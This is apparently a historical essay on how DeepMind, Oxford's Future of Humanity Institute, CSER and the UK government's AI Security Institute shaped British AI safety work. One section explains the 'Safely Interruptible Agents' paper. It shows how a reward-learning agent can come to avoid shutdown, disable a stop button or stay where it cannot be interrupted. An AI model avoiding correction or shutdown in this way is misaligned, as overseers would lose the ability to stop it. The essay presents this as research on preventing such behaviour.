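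The research didn't need DeepMind's results either. In 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote "Racing to the Precipice", a mathematical model of teams competing to build AI. The model uses no data from any laboratory. In it, each team can save time by skimping on safety, and if the first to finish takes the whole prize, every team has a reason to skimp more than it would like.

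CSER, founded two years after DeepMind, is the hardest case because its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was also involved in DeepMind. His investment fund bought into DeepMind in its second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists him as a former DeepMind director. Fortune (2020) reports that investing in DeepMind first made him fear AI. If so, DeepMind could deserve some of the credit for CSER.

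Tallinn's own words from 2011 contradict this. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He already put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". This is better evidence than Fortune's article because he said it nine years earlier, much closer to the events.

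The emails that followed the call show how far Tallinn's thinking had gone, and the argument in them didn't depend on what DeepMind was doing. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that a superintelligent system might work like Google Maps. It would calculate the results of different actions and recommend the best, but never act, so there would be no need for a theory of how to make it friendly. Tallinn answered that anyone could add a few lines of code that carried out the recommendations. He also thought rival owners would be under enormous pressure to let their systems improve themselves. Karnofsky wasn't convinced, and thought careful owners would decline.

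Tallinn's seed money was already funding CSER in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind, so the sale didn't pay for the centre's start. At the reported prices, a 1% stake would have brought him $4 million to $6.5 million, a small sum compared with the $900 million fortune one magazine estimated he had in 2019. His stake didn't make CSER possible, though it may have made him more optimistic about DeepMind than an outsider would have been.

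The case is weaker for the years after 2014. Musk gave FHI money soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, and Ough calls his donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Musk already feared DeepMind, but the book influenced him too, and there is no way to tell how much each mattered. Still, FHI quite likely got some of its money because Musk feared DeepMind.

The bigger limit was that the centres employed few machine-learning researchers, and FHI's early technical work was mostly theory. In 2010, for example, Armstrong proposed a way to design an AI that would be indifferent to whether some event, such as its own shutdown, took place. Such an idea is valuable only if someone can build it into a real system. According to Sandberg, many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and FHI's staff started publishing at AI conferences partly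 to answer them.

FHI later did some experimental work. Owain Evans and two younger colleagues made a widely used test of whether language models tell the truth. Ough also gives the institute some credit for the method of training AI on human preferences, because Jan Leike and Paul Christiano had both spent time there. But they developed it at DeepMind and OpenAI, which had the computers and the engineers. If Britain had had only the university centres, it would probably have had much the same philosophers but much less technical research.

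### One small network

The same few people appear in the early history of both DeepMind and the universities. In the 1990s Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all belonged to the Extropians, an online community of people who hoped that technology would let them live indefinitely. Yudkowsky went on to the Singularity Institute, which gave Legg a prize and introduced Hassabis to his first investor. FHI helped launch the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong grew out of it. Shulman, who objected to Legg's forecasts in 2009, later wrote with Bostrom. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, joined Tallinn's call with Karnofsky in 2011 and said he found the Singularity Institute's ideas too vague. Karnofsky later helped run Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor.

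The network looks like a common cause of DeepMind and the university centres, as the railway was of the hotel and the restaurants in the seaside town example.

Tallinn told Karnofsky that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of between two and five. That belief gave him a reason to back both a company like DeepMind and a centre like CSER at about the same time.

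The network explains a shared worry and the first money DeepMind raised, but it doesn't explain Hassabis's interest in the brain or the involvement of Suleyman, who had no visible connection with it. On the university side, Martin and the Leverhulme Trust were outsiders with large sums to give. Rees had come to the subject through the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss the dangers of weapons, and would have written about the end of civilisation even without the Extropians.

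The network also can't explain why any of this happened in Britain. It operated mostly online, and its best-known institution was in California. Bostrom and Sandberg are Swedish, Tallinn is Estonian and Legg is a New Zealander. Bostrom, Sandberg and Legg came to Britain because Oxford or UCL offered them a post.

The near-simultaneous growth of DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) seems to have had two common causes, a small international group that took AGI seriously and a few British universities willing to employ some of its members. Neither would have been enough alone, since plenty of countries have good universities but no FHI, and the Singularity Institute had the ideas for years without a university. Together, these causes explain the timing better than any influence of one organisation on the other, though they don't rule out later influence.

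### The end of FHI

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from hiring or raising money. FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy, and one administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

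The institute was also difficult to work with. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter in which he praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management. The governance team left the university the same year and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level.

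In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Oxford hasn't contradicted this.

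None of these accounts links the closure to DeepMind, although companies that could pay far more than a university probably made it harder to keep people during a hiring freeze.

Most of the senior staff stayed in the field, though not all in Britain. Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. Sandberg joined a new institute in Stockholm, the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Ord went to the Oxford Martin School, which Martin had endowed, and by 2025 he was also working with MacAskill at Forethought, an independent non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Dozens of former colleagues work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, but no one has published a count of how many of those jobs are in Britain. Bostrom left academia and says he can't imagine going back. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced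 a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely different staff.

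## Who moved between DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge, and which way did ideas travel?

Oxford built FHI without DeepMind's help, but FHI and DeepMind later worked closely together. In 2016 their researchers met every week and held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety that alternated between Oxford and London.

### Weekly meetings

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) described these meetings in its review of 2016. At the most recent seminar before the review, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind gave an overview of his work on models of agents, and Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, a proposal for machines to learn what people want by working alongside them. The proposal came from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, so the British researchers spent some of their time together learning about work done in California.

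These meetings are the clearest case so far in which DeepMind's London location mattered. MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, was also a close partner of FHI, but it was in Berkeley. Ten of its members flew to Oxford for a week in May 2016, and the two institutes then ran a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley. Weekly meetings would have been impractical at that distance. Video calls could have replaced some of them, but FHI had only about 24 people, including associates and support staff, and could meet a partner an hour away much more easily.

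The seminars produced fewer papers than their schedule suggests. FHI's review describes "a series of internationally recognized papers" with DeepMind, but it lists only two with a co-author from the company, Orseau in both cases. One was a theoretical paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter, Legg's former supervisor, and two others from Hutter's circle. They could easily have written it without any seminar. The other was "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Orseau and FHI's Stuart Armstrong. More than a hundred media articles mentioned it, and Hassabis and Legg both pinned tweets about it.

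### The stop-button problem

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong asked how people could keep stopping a machine that learns from reward without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. The reward for outside work is higher because the owners want it done first. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward.

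Ignoring walking time, outside work now earns an average reward of 0.5, less than sorting. A robot that learns from experience will therefore stay indoors, without rebelling or needing to know what a shutdown is. In other settings, the same kind of learning could lead a machine to disable its stop button, or to seek out interruptions if they brought high rewards.

Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's memory, an apparently easy solution, would leave it with no memory of rainy trips, so it would learn that it never rains. Armstrong warned in Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) that such deletions change an agent's behaviour "in unfortunate ways".

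Orseau and Armstrong instead treated an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. The designers specify three things:

- a rule for when to interrupt, such as a signal from a remote control;
- the behaviour to impose, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff;
- a probability, θ, that the interruption takes effect once the rule calls for it.

The third is included because an agent that people always stop in some situation never finds out what would have happened next. So θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 as the agent learns.

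An agent is safely interruptible, in the stronger of the paper's two senses, if it meets this condition whatever the rule and the imposed behaviour, for some suitable schedule of θ:

V\*<sub>t</sub> − V<sub>t</sub> → 0 as t → ∞

Here V\*<sub>t</sub> is the reward that the best possible behaviour would bring from time t onwards if nobody ever interrupted again. V<sub>t</sub> is what the agent's own learned behaviour would bring on the same assumption. Both start from the same history, with all its interruptions. The agent must therefore end up acting as well as if it expected no more of them. (The weaker sense requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.)

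An agent that maximizes its reward can still fail to meet this condition, as a small example in the paper shows. A robot in room 1 can do a job that gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it there, or one that gives a reward of 1 and takes it to room 2. In room 2, another job gives a reward of 1 and takes it back. People interrupt the robot only in room 2, at least half the time, and it gets no reward for an interrupted step. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

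| Plan | Value if nobody interrupts | Value with interruptions in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go back and forth | 2 | Below 1.75 |
| Stay in room 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A robot that treats interruptions as part of its task stays in room 1, where nobody can interrupt it. It permanently falls 0.2 short of the best uninterrupted behaviour, so it fails the test.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table, Q, with a score for every action in every situation, and after each step it moves the score of the action just taken towards a target. The targets differ in one term:

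- Q-learning: r + γ × (score of the best action available next)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (score of the action the agent actually takes next)

The reward just received is r, and γ is a discount on future rewards. Suppose the warehouse robot steps outside, which earns no reward in itself. Its table gives carrying a box a score of 1 and shutting down a score of 0, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning's target for stepping outside is 0.9 on both wet and dry days, because it uses the score of the best available action even if someone prevents the robot from taking it. Sarsa's target is 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. If half the days are wet, the average is 0.45, so Sarsa gradually lowers its score for going outside.

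A slightly modified version, Safe-Sarsa, fixes this. When someone interrupts the robot, Safe-Sarsa ignores the imposed action and computes its target from one that the robot's own policy would have chosen. Orseau and Armstrong proved that both Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible if the world has a finite number of situations, the agent can get from any situation to any other, and it keeps trying every action in each.

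Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weaker version for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They couldn't use AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg's thesis, because it doesn't explore enough to be sure of finding the best behaviour, so they adapted an agent devised by Hutter and Tor Lattimore. They offered the adapted agent as a counterexample to the argument by Bostrom, Armstrong's director at FHI, that a superintelligent machine might resist shutdown. Their proof showed that, in a restricted setting, this danger wasn't inevitable.

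### What the proof leaves out

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had already written a correct reward function, which is the hard part of most safety problems. Their guarantees also hold only in the limit of unlimited experience. For the ideal agent, they set θ, the probability that a press of the button works, at 1 − 1/log(t + 1). This rises so slowly that after a million steps, a press would still have about a 7% chance of failing at any given step. They left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

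They were also unsure whether every learning method could be made safe so easily, and gave policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, as a doubtful case. Developers now use related methods for much of their reinforcement learning on language models, so the result for Q-learning doesn't automatically apply to that training.

Scheduled interruptions are harder still. If the owners switch a robot off at two every morning, they want it to put down whatever it is carrying at five to two. An agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to put anything down. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

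"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) shows how ideas travelled from Oxford to DeepMind. Armstrong brought the problem, and Orseau's field was learning theory. Armstrong had already proposed paying an agent compensation to cancel out the effect of a single interruption, and he had worked with MIRI, where he also held a position, on how to make agents accept correction. The next year DeepMind's safety team included an off-switch world in its gridworlds. This turned a question from Oxford and Berkeley into a test that any machine-learning researcher could run, which Oxford couldn't easily have done alone.

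### Eight careers

People are easier to trace than ideas. These eight worked on safety, governance or related questions at DeepMind, and all but Krakovna had ties to a British university or to FHI:

| Person | Before DeepMind | At DeepMind | Afterwards or alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Doctorate in Australia, six months at FHI | About four years from 2016 | OpenAI from 2021, Anthropic from 2024 |
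| Richard Ngo | Oxford degree, FHI internship in 2018 | 2018–2020 | Doctoral study at Cambridge, OpenAI from 2021, now independent |
| Toby Shevlane | Cambridge degree, Oxford doctorate | Left by August 2025 | Co-founded a forecasting company in London |
| Allan Dafoe | Yale, then Oxford | By 2024, still there | Visiting fellowship at Oxford |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Policy paper with an FHI researcher, 2016 | By 2024, still there | – |
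| Henry Shevlin | Cambridge | From 2026 | Keeps his Cambridge post |
| Murray Shanahan | Imperial College London | From 2017 | Keeps his Imperial post |
| Victoria Krakovna | Doctorate and non-profit work in the United States | From 2016, still there in late 2025 | – |

The first five went from Oxford to DeepMind, some more directly than others. MDWiki's *Jan Leike* describes a six-month fellowship at FHI before he joined the company, and he remained an FHI research associate afterwards, still holding that title when Wiblin and Harris interviewed him in March 2018. Ngo spent three months at FHI as a safety intern and started at DeepMind the following month, according to *Richard Ngo* in The Org, a business directory. Shevlane's own web page, *Toby Shevlane*, describes an Oxford doctorate on the risks of AI spreading to more users, alongside part-time work at the Centre for the Governance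 of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe founded at FHI. He then joined DeepMind's strategy and governance team.

Nobody in the table left DeepMind for a permanent university job. Ngo came closest, as a doctoral student in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, but he soon left for OpenAI. The universities mostly got back only part of a person's time. Dafoe works for Google DeepMind but is also listed as a visiting fellow at Oxford (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Allan Dafoe*) and a research affiliate at Cambridge (CSER, *Allan Dafoe*). Shevlin kept his post as associate director for education at the Leverhulme Centre, where he oversees more than 100 graduate students (Shevlin, 2026). His work at DeepMind is on machine minds and relationships between people and AI, topics not closely related to preventing catastrophe.

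Leike and Ngo left for American companies. Leike joined OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he co-leads the Alignment Science team, according to MATS's *Jan Leike*. Ngo was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI when Filan interviewed him for *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). Foresight Institute's *Richard Ngo* now describes him as independent. Shevlane also left DeepMind but stayed in London. UKTN's *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth with 3m* (2025) reports that he founded Mantic, based in Camden, with Ben Day, who has a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning.

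### What a list of careers can show

A list like this shows that people took this route and in what order, but not how many did. Leike and Dafoe are easy to find because they became prominent. A doctoral student who left DeepMind after a year to teach, or who turned down an offer there and stayed at Oxford, probably has no biography online.

Most of FHI's leading researchers don't seem to have gone to DeepMind. When Oxford described its AI safety research to national assessors in 2021, it named eight researchers, including Bostrom, Armstrong, Evans and Dafoe. Only Dafoe is known to have taken a job at DeepMind. Among the others, Eric Drexler is now at RAND Europe and Ben Garfinkel runs GovAI, according to GovAI's *Team*. The list wasn't chosen for its DeepMind links, but it is also biased, towards senior people with publications.

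It is also hard to tell from these careers whether DeepMind made anybody care about safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, Krakovna says she became convinced of the importance of AI safety during her doctorate, through the rationality community, the circle around Yudkowsky's writing. She had helped found the institute before she joined DeepMind. Leike had been at FHI, Dafoe had been studying the politics of AI, and Shanahan had published a book on the technological singularity in 2015. Farquhar's 2016 paper was about insuring against accidents in dangerous virus research, so he was already working on catastrophes, though of another kind.

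DeepMind doesn't seem to have persuaded any of these people to take up AI safety. Most of them would probably have worked on it, or on related questions, anyway. But the company could change where they worked and what resources they had, and both mattered a great deal for the technical researchers.

At least four of the eight also came to Britain from abroad: Leike from Australia, Dafoe and Krakovna from the United States, and Ngo from New Zealand. Leike came for FHI, Ngo and Dafoe came for Oxford, and only Krakovna seems to have come for DeepMind.

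### What Oxford told the assessors

The University of Oxford's *AI*, a 2021 impact case study, makes the strongest official claim that FHI changed what companies do. British universities write these case studies for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps decide how much public research money each of them gets. Oxford therefore had every reason to claim as much influence as the evidence would support.

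The case study lists DeepMind under changes to institutions' policies. It says that FHI researchers worked closely with DeepMind, the Bank of England and two other bodies, and that this contributed to their emerging policies on ethical AI. Its evidence for all four is a list of talks, including one Bostrom gave at DeepMind on 22 September 2014. It also quotes Orseau saying there was "no doubt" FHI and DeepMind would work together again. The quotation comes from publicity for the interruptibility paper, which Orseau co-wrote, and also appears in Pickles's 2016 article *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*. Orseau's praise for a joint project isn't evidence that DeepMind changed a policy, and the case study doesn't name any DeepMind policy that changed.

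DeepMind may have changed its internal rules without telling anyone, and the secrecy around its ethics board makes that plausible. Still, if Oxford's researchers had known of a specific change, they would probably have mentioned it here.

The case for OpenAI is stronger. In April 2020, FHI researchers contributed to an OpenAI-led report on how developers could back up claims about their systems, for example through outside audits. OpenAI said that month that it would adopt several of the recommendations, but the case study cites no later evidence that it did. The case study also describes Miles Brundage as leading the FHI contributors, although its own staff list dates his departure from Oxford to August 2018.

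The best-documented influence of Oxford's ideas was on an American foundation, Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive had named *Superintelligence* as one of the reasons he came to take the risk from AI seriously, and the foundation had committed about $115 million to work on that risk since 2015. It also called FHI an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". Open Philanthropy was FHI's biggest donor and so hardly neutral, but the money is the most convincing evidence of Oxford's influence, because donors seldom put that much behind an idea they don't believe.

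After 2020, Oxford's ideas reached DeepMind more directly because the company hired the people who had them. Dafoe, a former Oxford professor, says in *Select Recorded Talks* that by July 2024 he was overseeing DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities, its risk assessments and its strategy on frontier AI. His work in that job probably affects company policy more than visiting lectures would, though Google doesn't necessarily do what he recommends.

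### Did DeepMind keep researchers in Britain or drain the universities?

On the favourable reading, DeepMind gave safety researchers a reason to stay in Britain. Leike is the best example. In 2016 he had a doctorate in reinforcement learning and a six-month fellowship. FHI raised £1.4 million in new pledges that year for all its work, including biotechnology and philosophy, and had far less computing power than DeepMind. Most of the obvious alternatives for him, such as OpenAI, MIRI and Russell's group, were around San Francisco. DeepMind probably kept him in Britain about four years longer than Oxford could have.

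Leike's career can also support the hostile reading. Oxford hired a promising researcher, DeepMind took him within months, and he later went to OpenAI. He would have counted as retained talent in 2018 and as a loss to California in 2021. Whether DeepMind helped Britain keep him depends on what he would have done without it, and he seems more likely to have moved to California in 2016 than to have spent a decade at Oxford. For researchers like him, DeepMind mostly delayed their departure, and they did their work in Britain in the meantime.

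The charge of draining the universities is stronger for machine learning as a whole. *Warning over brain drain of European AI talent to industry* (Times Higher Education, 2018) describes a report by the publisher Elsevier suggesting that American technology companies were luring leading researchers out of universities at an increasing rate. A year earlier, in Microsoft's *UK has a window of opportunity to lead the AI revolution*, Chris Bishop, who ran the company's research laboratory in Cambridge, had warned of "a depletion of talent in academia" that could harm future generations. Microsoft was also hiring in that market. DeepMind hired heavily in Britain, but British universities would have lost people to Google, Microsoft and Facebook without it.

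Technology companies, including DeepMind, were hiring doctoral supervisors away from the university departments that trained future safety researchers. Leike told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that DeepMind's safety team would love to hire more people with doctorates in machine learning, and those people came from the same departments. Nobody has worked out how many safety doctorates were never written as a result. The number could be very small, because hardly any British professors outside Oxford and Cambridge were offering such projects.

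Shared jobs partly offset the effect of the hiring rush on universities. Shanahan negotiated his in 2017 because he was worried about that effect, and it let Imperial keep a professor whom DeepMind might otherwise have hired full-time. But shared jobs also mean that more of the academics who might criticise Google now work for it. This is a particular problem in governance, where judging the companies is part of the job.

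On the strategic side, losing people to DeepMind doesn't seem to have done lasting damage. GovAI lost its founder to the company and still grew. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, about as many as all of FHI had at its peak, and spending of $11.9 million that year. Some people leaving GovAI's training programmes go to Google DeepMind, while others go to Anthropic, AISI and several think tanks. About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship.

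GovAI left Oxford in April 2025, when it moved its British office to King's Cross in London. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the same district, though GovAI said it moved for better access to the field in general. That October it started its first American fellowship, in Washington, and its British arm is now legally the subsidiary of an American non-profit. British safety research is being drawn towards the United States in ways that have nothing to do with DeepMind.

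## Did DeepMind bring the British government to AI safety?

In March 2023 the British government planned to divide responsibility for AI among its existing regulators, according to Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). In November it founded AISI. How much credit DeepMind deserves for this depends on who changed ministers' minds in those eight months. Hassabis is an obvious candidate, since he had advised the government for almost five years.

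### Advisers and policy staff before 2023

Hassabis became an adviser to the new Office for Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. The UK government presented the post as part of a plan to lead a fast-growing industry (*World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*). A separate new body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was responsible for ethics and had its own chair. Flood (2018) quotes the digital secretary, Matt Hancock, boasting that Britain had "the world's best AI company". Ministers at the time seem to have valued DeepMind mainly as a national success.

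In a post quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *DeepMind co-founder among experts to advise Government on using AI* (2018), Hassabis said he was excited to help Britain "stay at the forefront of developing safe & ethical AI". His later advice to officials isn't public. If he spent those years asking for a body to test AI for catastrophic risks, the March 2023 plan suggests that nobody had acted on his request. He may still have made ministers more willing to listen later, which wouldn't be visible in policy.

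DeepMind also hired people who knew how government worked. Verity Harding advised the deputy prime minister, Nick Clegg, on home affairs and justice until 2013, then went to Google. In 2016 she became DeepMind's first global head of policy, and she set up its Ethics & Society unit the next year. Companies hire former ministerial advisers partly for their contacts in government, but Harding is unlikely to have linked DeepMind to the Conservative government of 2023. Clegg's party left office in 2015, and by 2022 she was running her own consultancy and a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge.

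### The Downing Street meeting

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the change. In April 2023 the government set up a taskforce on AI, modelled on its Covid vaccine unit and soon backed by £100 million. TIME doesn't name anyone who proposed the taskforce.

On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. After a discussion of the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing it to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit that autumn and got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release. Britain was the first country to get such an agreement.

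In TIME's account, Sunak raised the subject and the three executives answered him, which counts against the idea that Hassabis used the meeting to convert him. But the declaration that fits TIME's description, a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI signed by all three executives, came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Either Sunak had heard about it early or TIME's two anonymous sources conflated separate conversations. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) confirms that the four discussed "existential threats" but doesn't record who brought them up.

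### What Sunak said about DeepMind

Three weeks later Sunak opened London Tech Week. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, pointed out that Google had chosen Britain as the place to unite its whole AI division "under the leadership of a Brit", and named Hassabis. This was part of his argument that Britain was a good place to start and run a technology company. He turned to safety later in the speech, saying that the pioneers of AI were themselves warning of extreme risks, "and that's why leading on AI also means leading on AI safety." He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He also held a public conversation with Hassabis at the conference, and Tech Monitor published a picture of the two together.

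This speech is the best evidence for DeepMind's influence. In arguing that Britain should lead on safety, Sunak assumed that it already led on AI, and DeepMind was by far the strongest support for that assumption. The same promise would have sounded odd from a prime minister whose country had no frontier laboratory.

Sunak then left DeepMind out of his argument. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, on 26 October, Sunak (2023) announced the new institute without mentioning the company. He quoted the extinction statement and said that leaders had to take these risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers warned of them. He didn't think the companies should be "marking their own homework". He thought Britain was well placed to assess their models because it had won "privileged access to their models" in May. He did add that all the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European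 headquarters. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, in November, Sunak (2023) invoked Alan Turing, the wartime codebreakers and Stephen Hawking, but again didn't mention DeepMind.

### From the taskforce to AISI

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, took charge of the taskforce in June 2023. He recalls in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department responsible for it had one AI researcher at the time, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state.

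Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that Sunak had announced the summit on a trip to the United States the week before his June speech. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks. Eleven countries and the main AI companies agreed to work together on safety testing. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, seven companies had published their safety policies beforehand: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Founders of DeepMind ran two of the seven, since Suleyman had left to start Inflection, but all seven published their policies at the government's request.

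Sunak is the person on record as pushing for nearly all of these steps. He said at Bletchley that he had called the summit, and that he and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, had decided to set up institutes in both countries. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, a Labour prime minister with no party reason to flatter a Conservative, gave Sunak the credit for AISI in evidence to MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The government has also singled out Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with "a leading role" in establishing AISI.

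The record shows only that DeepMind supported the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists the company with OpenAI, Japan and Canada among the institute's backers. DeepMind welcomed the institute on the day it opened, which is much less than asking for one. Companies lobby in private, so Hassabis may have done more, but so may Altman and Amodei.

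### Did having DeepMind in London give officials more access?

The companies had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models, but at first nobody knew what this meant. TIME reports that in the negotiations that followed, officials asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Having them lets a tester study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The weights are also a company's most valuable property, and anyone who steals them has the model. The companies refused outright because they feared that if one government got the weights, others would ask, including undemocratic ones.

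Officials soon found that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat window, and dropped the request. That left the worry that a company might watch the tests on its own computers and adjust the model to pass. The two sides settled on three arrangements:

- The companies kept no logs of AISI's tests.
- Individual testers didn't have to identify themselves.
- AISI's staff entered nothing classified, and asked about harmless stand-ins for dangerous things.

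Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, explained that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could give the same advice for a deadly one, so testers can use the harmless virus as a stand-in and needn't mention the deadly one. These tests can find dangers but can't show that a model has none. Irving said AISI would ask for weights again if it needed them.

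Nothing in this account suggests that DeepMind treated its home government better than the Californian companies did. AISI tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, as well as one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the tests when they launched their models. The Gemini Ultra test became public through TIME's sources, two of whom said it had found no significant new risks. DeepMind is based a few miles from Downing Street, but it belongs to an American company, and British ministers had little more legal power over it than over its rivals.

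### Whom AISI hired

DeepMind's contribution is easier to see in AISI's staff. Hogarth named four research leaders in May 2024, when the institute had just over 30 technical researchers:

| Person | Role in May 2024 | Came from | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Google DeepMind | Earlier at OpenAI |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Oxford | Earlier at DeepMind |
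| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford | Doctorate at Cambridge |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | Doctorate at Oxford, early member of GovAI |

Two of the four had worked at DeepMind, two at OpenAI, and three had ties to Oxford. The group is too small for the differences to mean much, but these backgrounds don't suggest a government office staffed from DeepMind.

The count understates Irving's importance. At OpenAI in San Francisco, he was the lead author of the proposal for debate between AI systems. He then moved to DeepMind in London to lead the Scalable Alignment team, so he was already in the city when the government needed someone senior who knew how to run technical safety research. Few people in Britain had that experience in 2023, and most of them must have got it at DeepMind. By employing Irving in London, DeepMind clearly changed British research outside the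 company, though OpenAI deserves some of the credit too.

AISI didn't find all the people it wanted in London. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there and also to work closely with the Americans.

Leung is the strongest example of Oxford's influence. She worked on AI governance there before going to OpenAI, and in October 2023 she joined the government, taking what TIME's *Jade Leung* calls a big pay cut. By then the taskforce was six months old and the summit was weeks away. Oxford's governance researchers may have shaped what AISI did, but her arrival can't explain why ministers wanted a taskforce.

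The AI Security Institute still reports funding of £66 million a year, but it lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so the press figure of 100 employees is probably too low. Its director, Henry de Zoete, is an investor and former AI adviser to the prime minister. Summerfield is still a research director, and Irving is no longer listed among the leaders. The other research director, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to invent better algorithms. That background reflects DeepMind's general strength in machine learning more than its safety research.

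The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a new memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research, which AISI describes as an expansion of their existing collaboration. Such memoranda aren't normally legally binding. Joint research could give AISI's staff a closer view of how a frontier company works than testing finished models does, but it also gives them another reason to stay on good terms with the company whose models they test.

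### Other reasons for the change

ChatGPT explains the timing better than anything DeepMind did. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and within six months the heads of three AI companies had met in the cabinet room. Hassabis had been available to give advice since 2018, but that had not led to such a meeting. DeepMind did contribute indirectly, because its sale to Google helped lead to OpenAI's founding. But ChatGPT alarmed governments everywhere, so it can't explain why Britain moved first.

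The open letters of 2023 have the same limitation. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The extinction statement followed in May, and it clearly impressed Sunak, who was still quoting it five months later. Hassabis's signature helped, since a warning carries more weight from someone who builds the technology. But hundreds of experts signed, including the heads of DeepMind's two main rivals, and Sunak would hardly have ignored the statement if Hassabis hadn't signed.

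Advisers are a better explanation for Britain in particular. Hogarth, de Zoete and Matt Clifford, another of the prime minister's AI advisers, all came from investing or start-ups and none from DeepMind. Hogarth called AISI a "startup inside the government", and it does look like something investors would design, because it is small, hires quickly and is separate from the regulators. But their advice is as private as Hassabis's. Their closeness to the decision is suggestive, but it isn't evidence of what they recommended.

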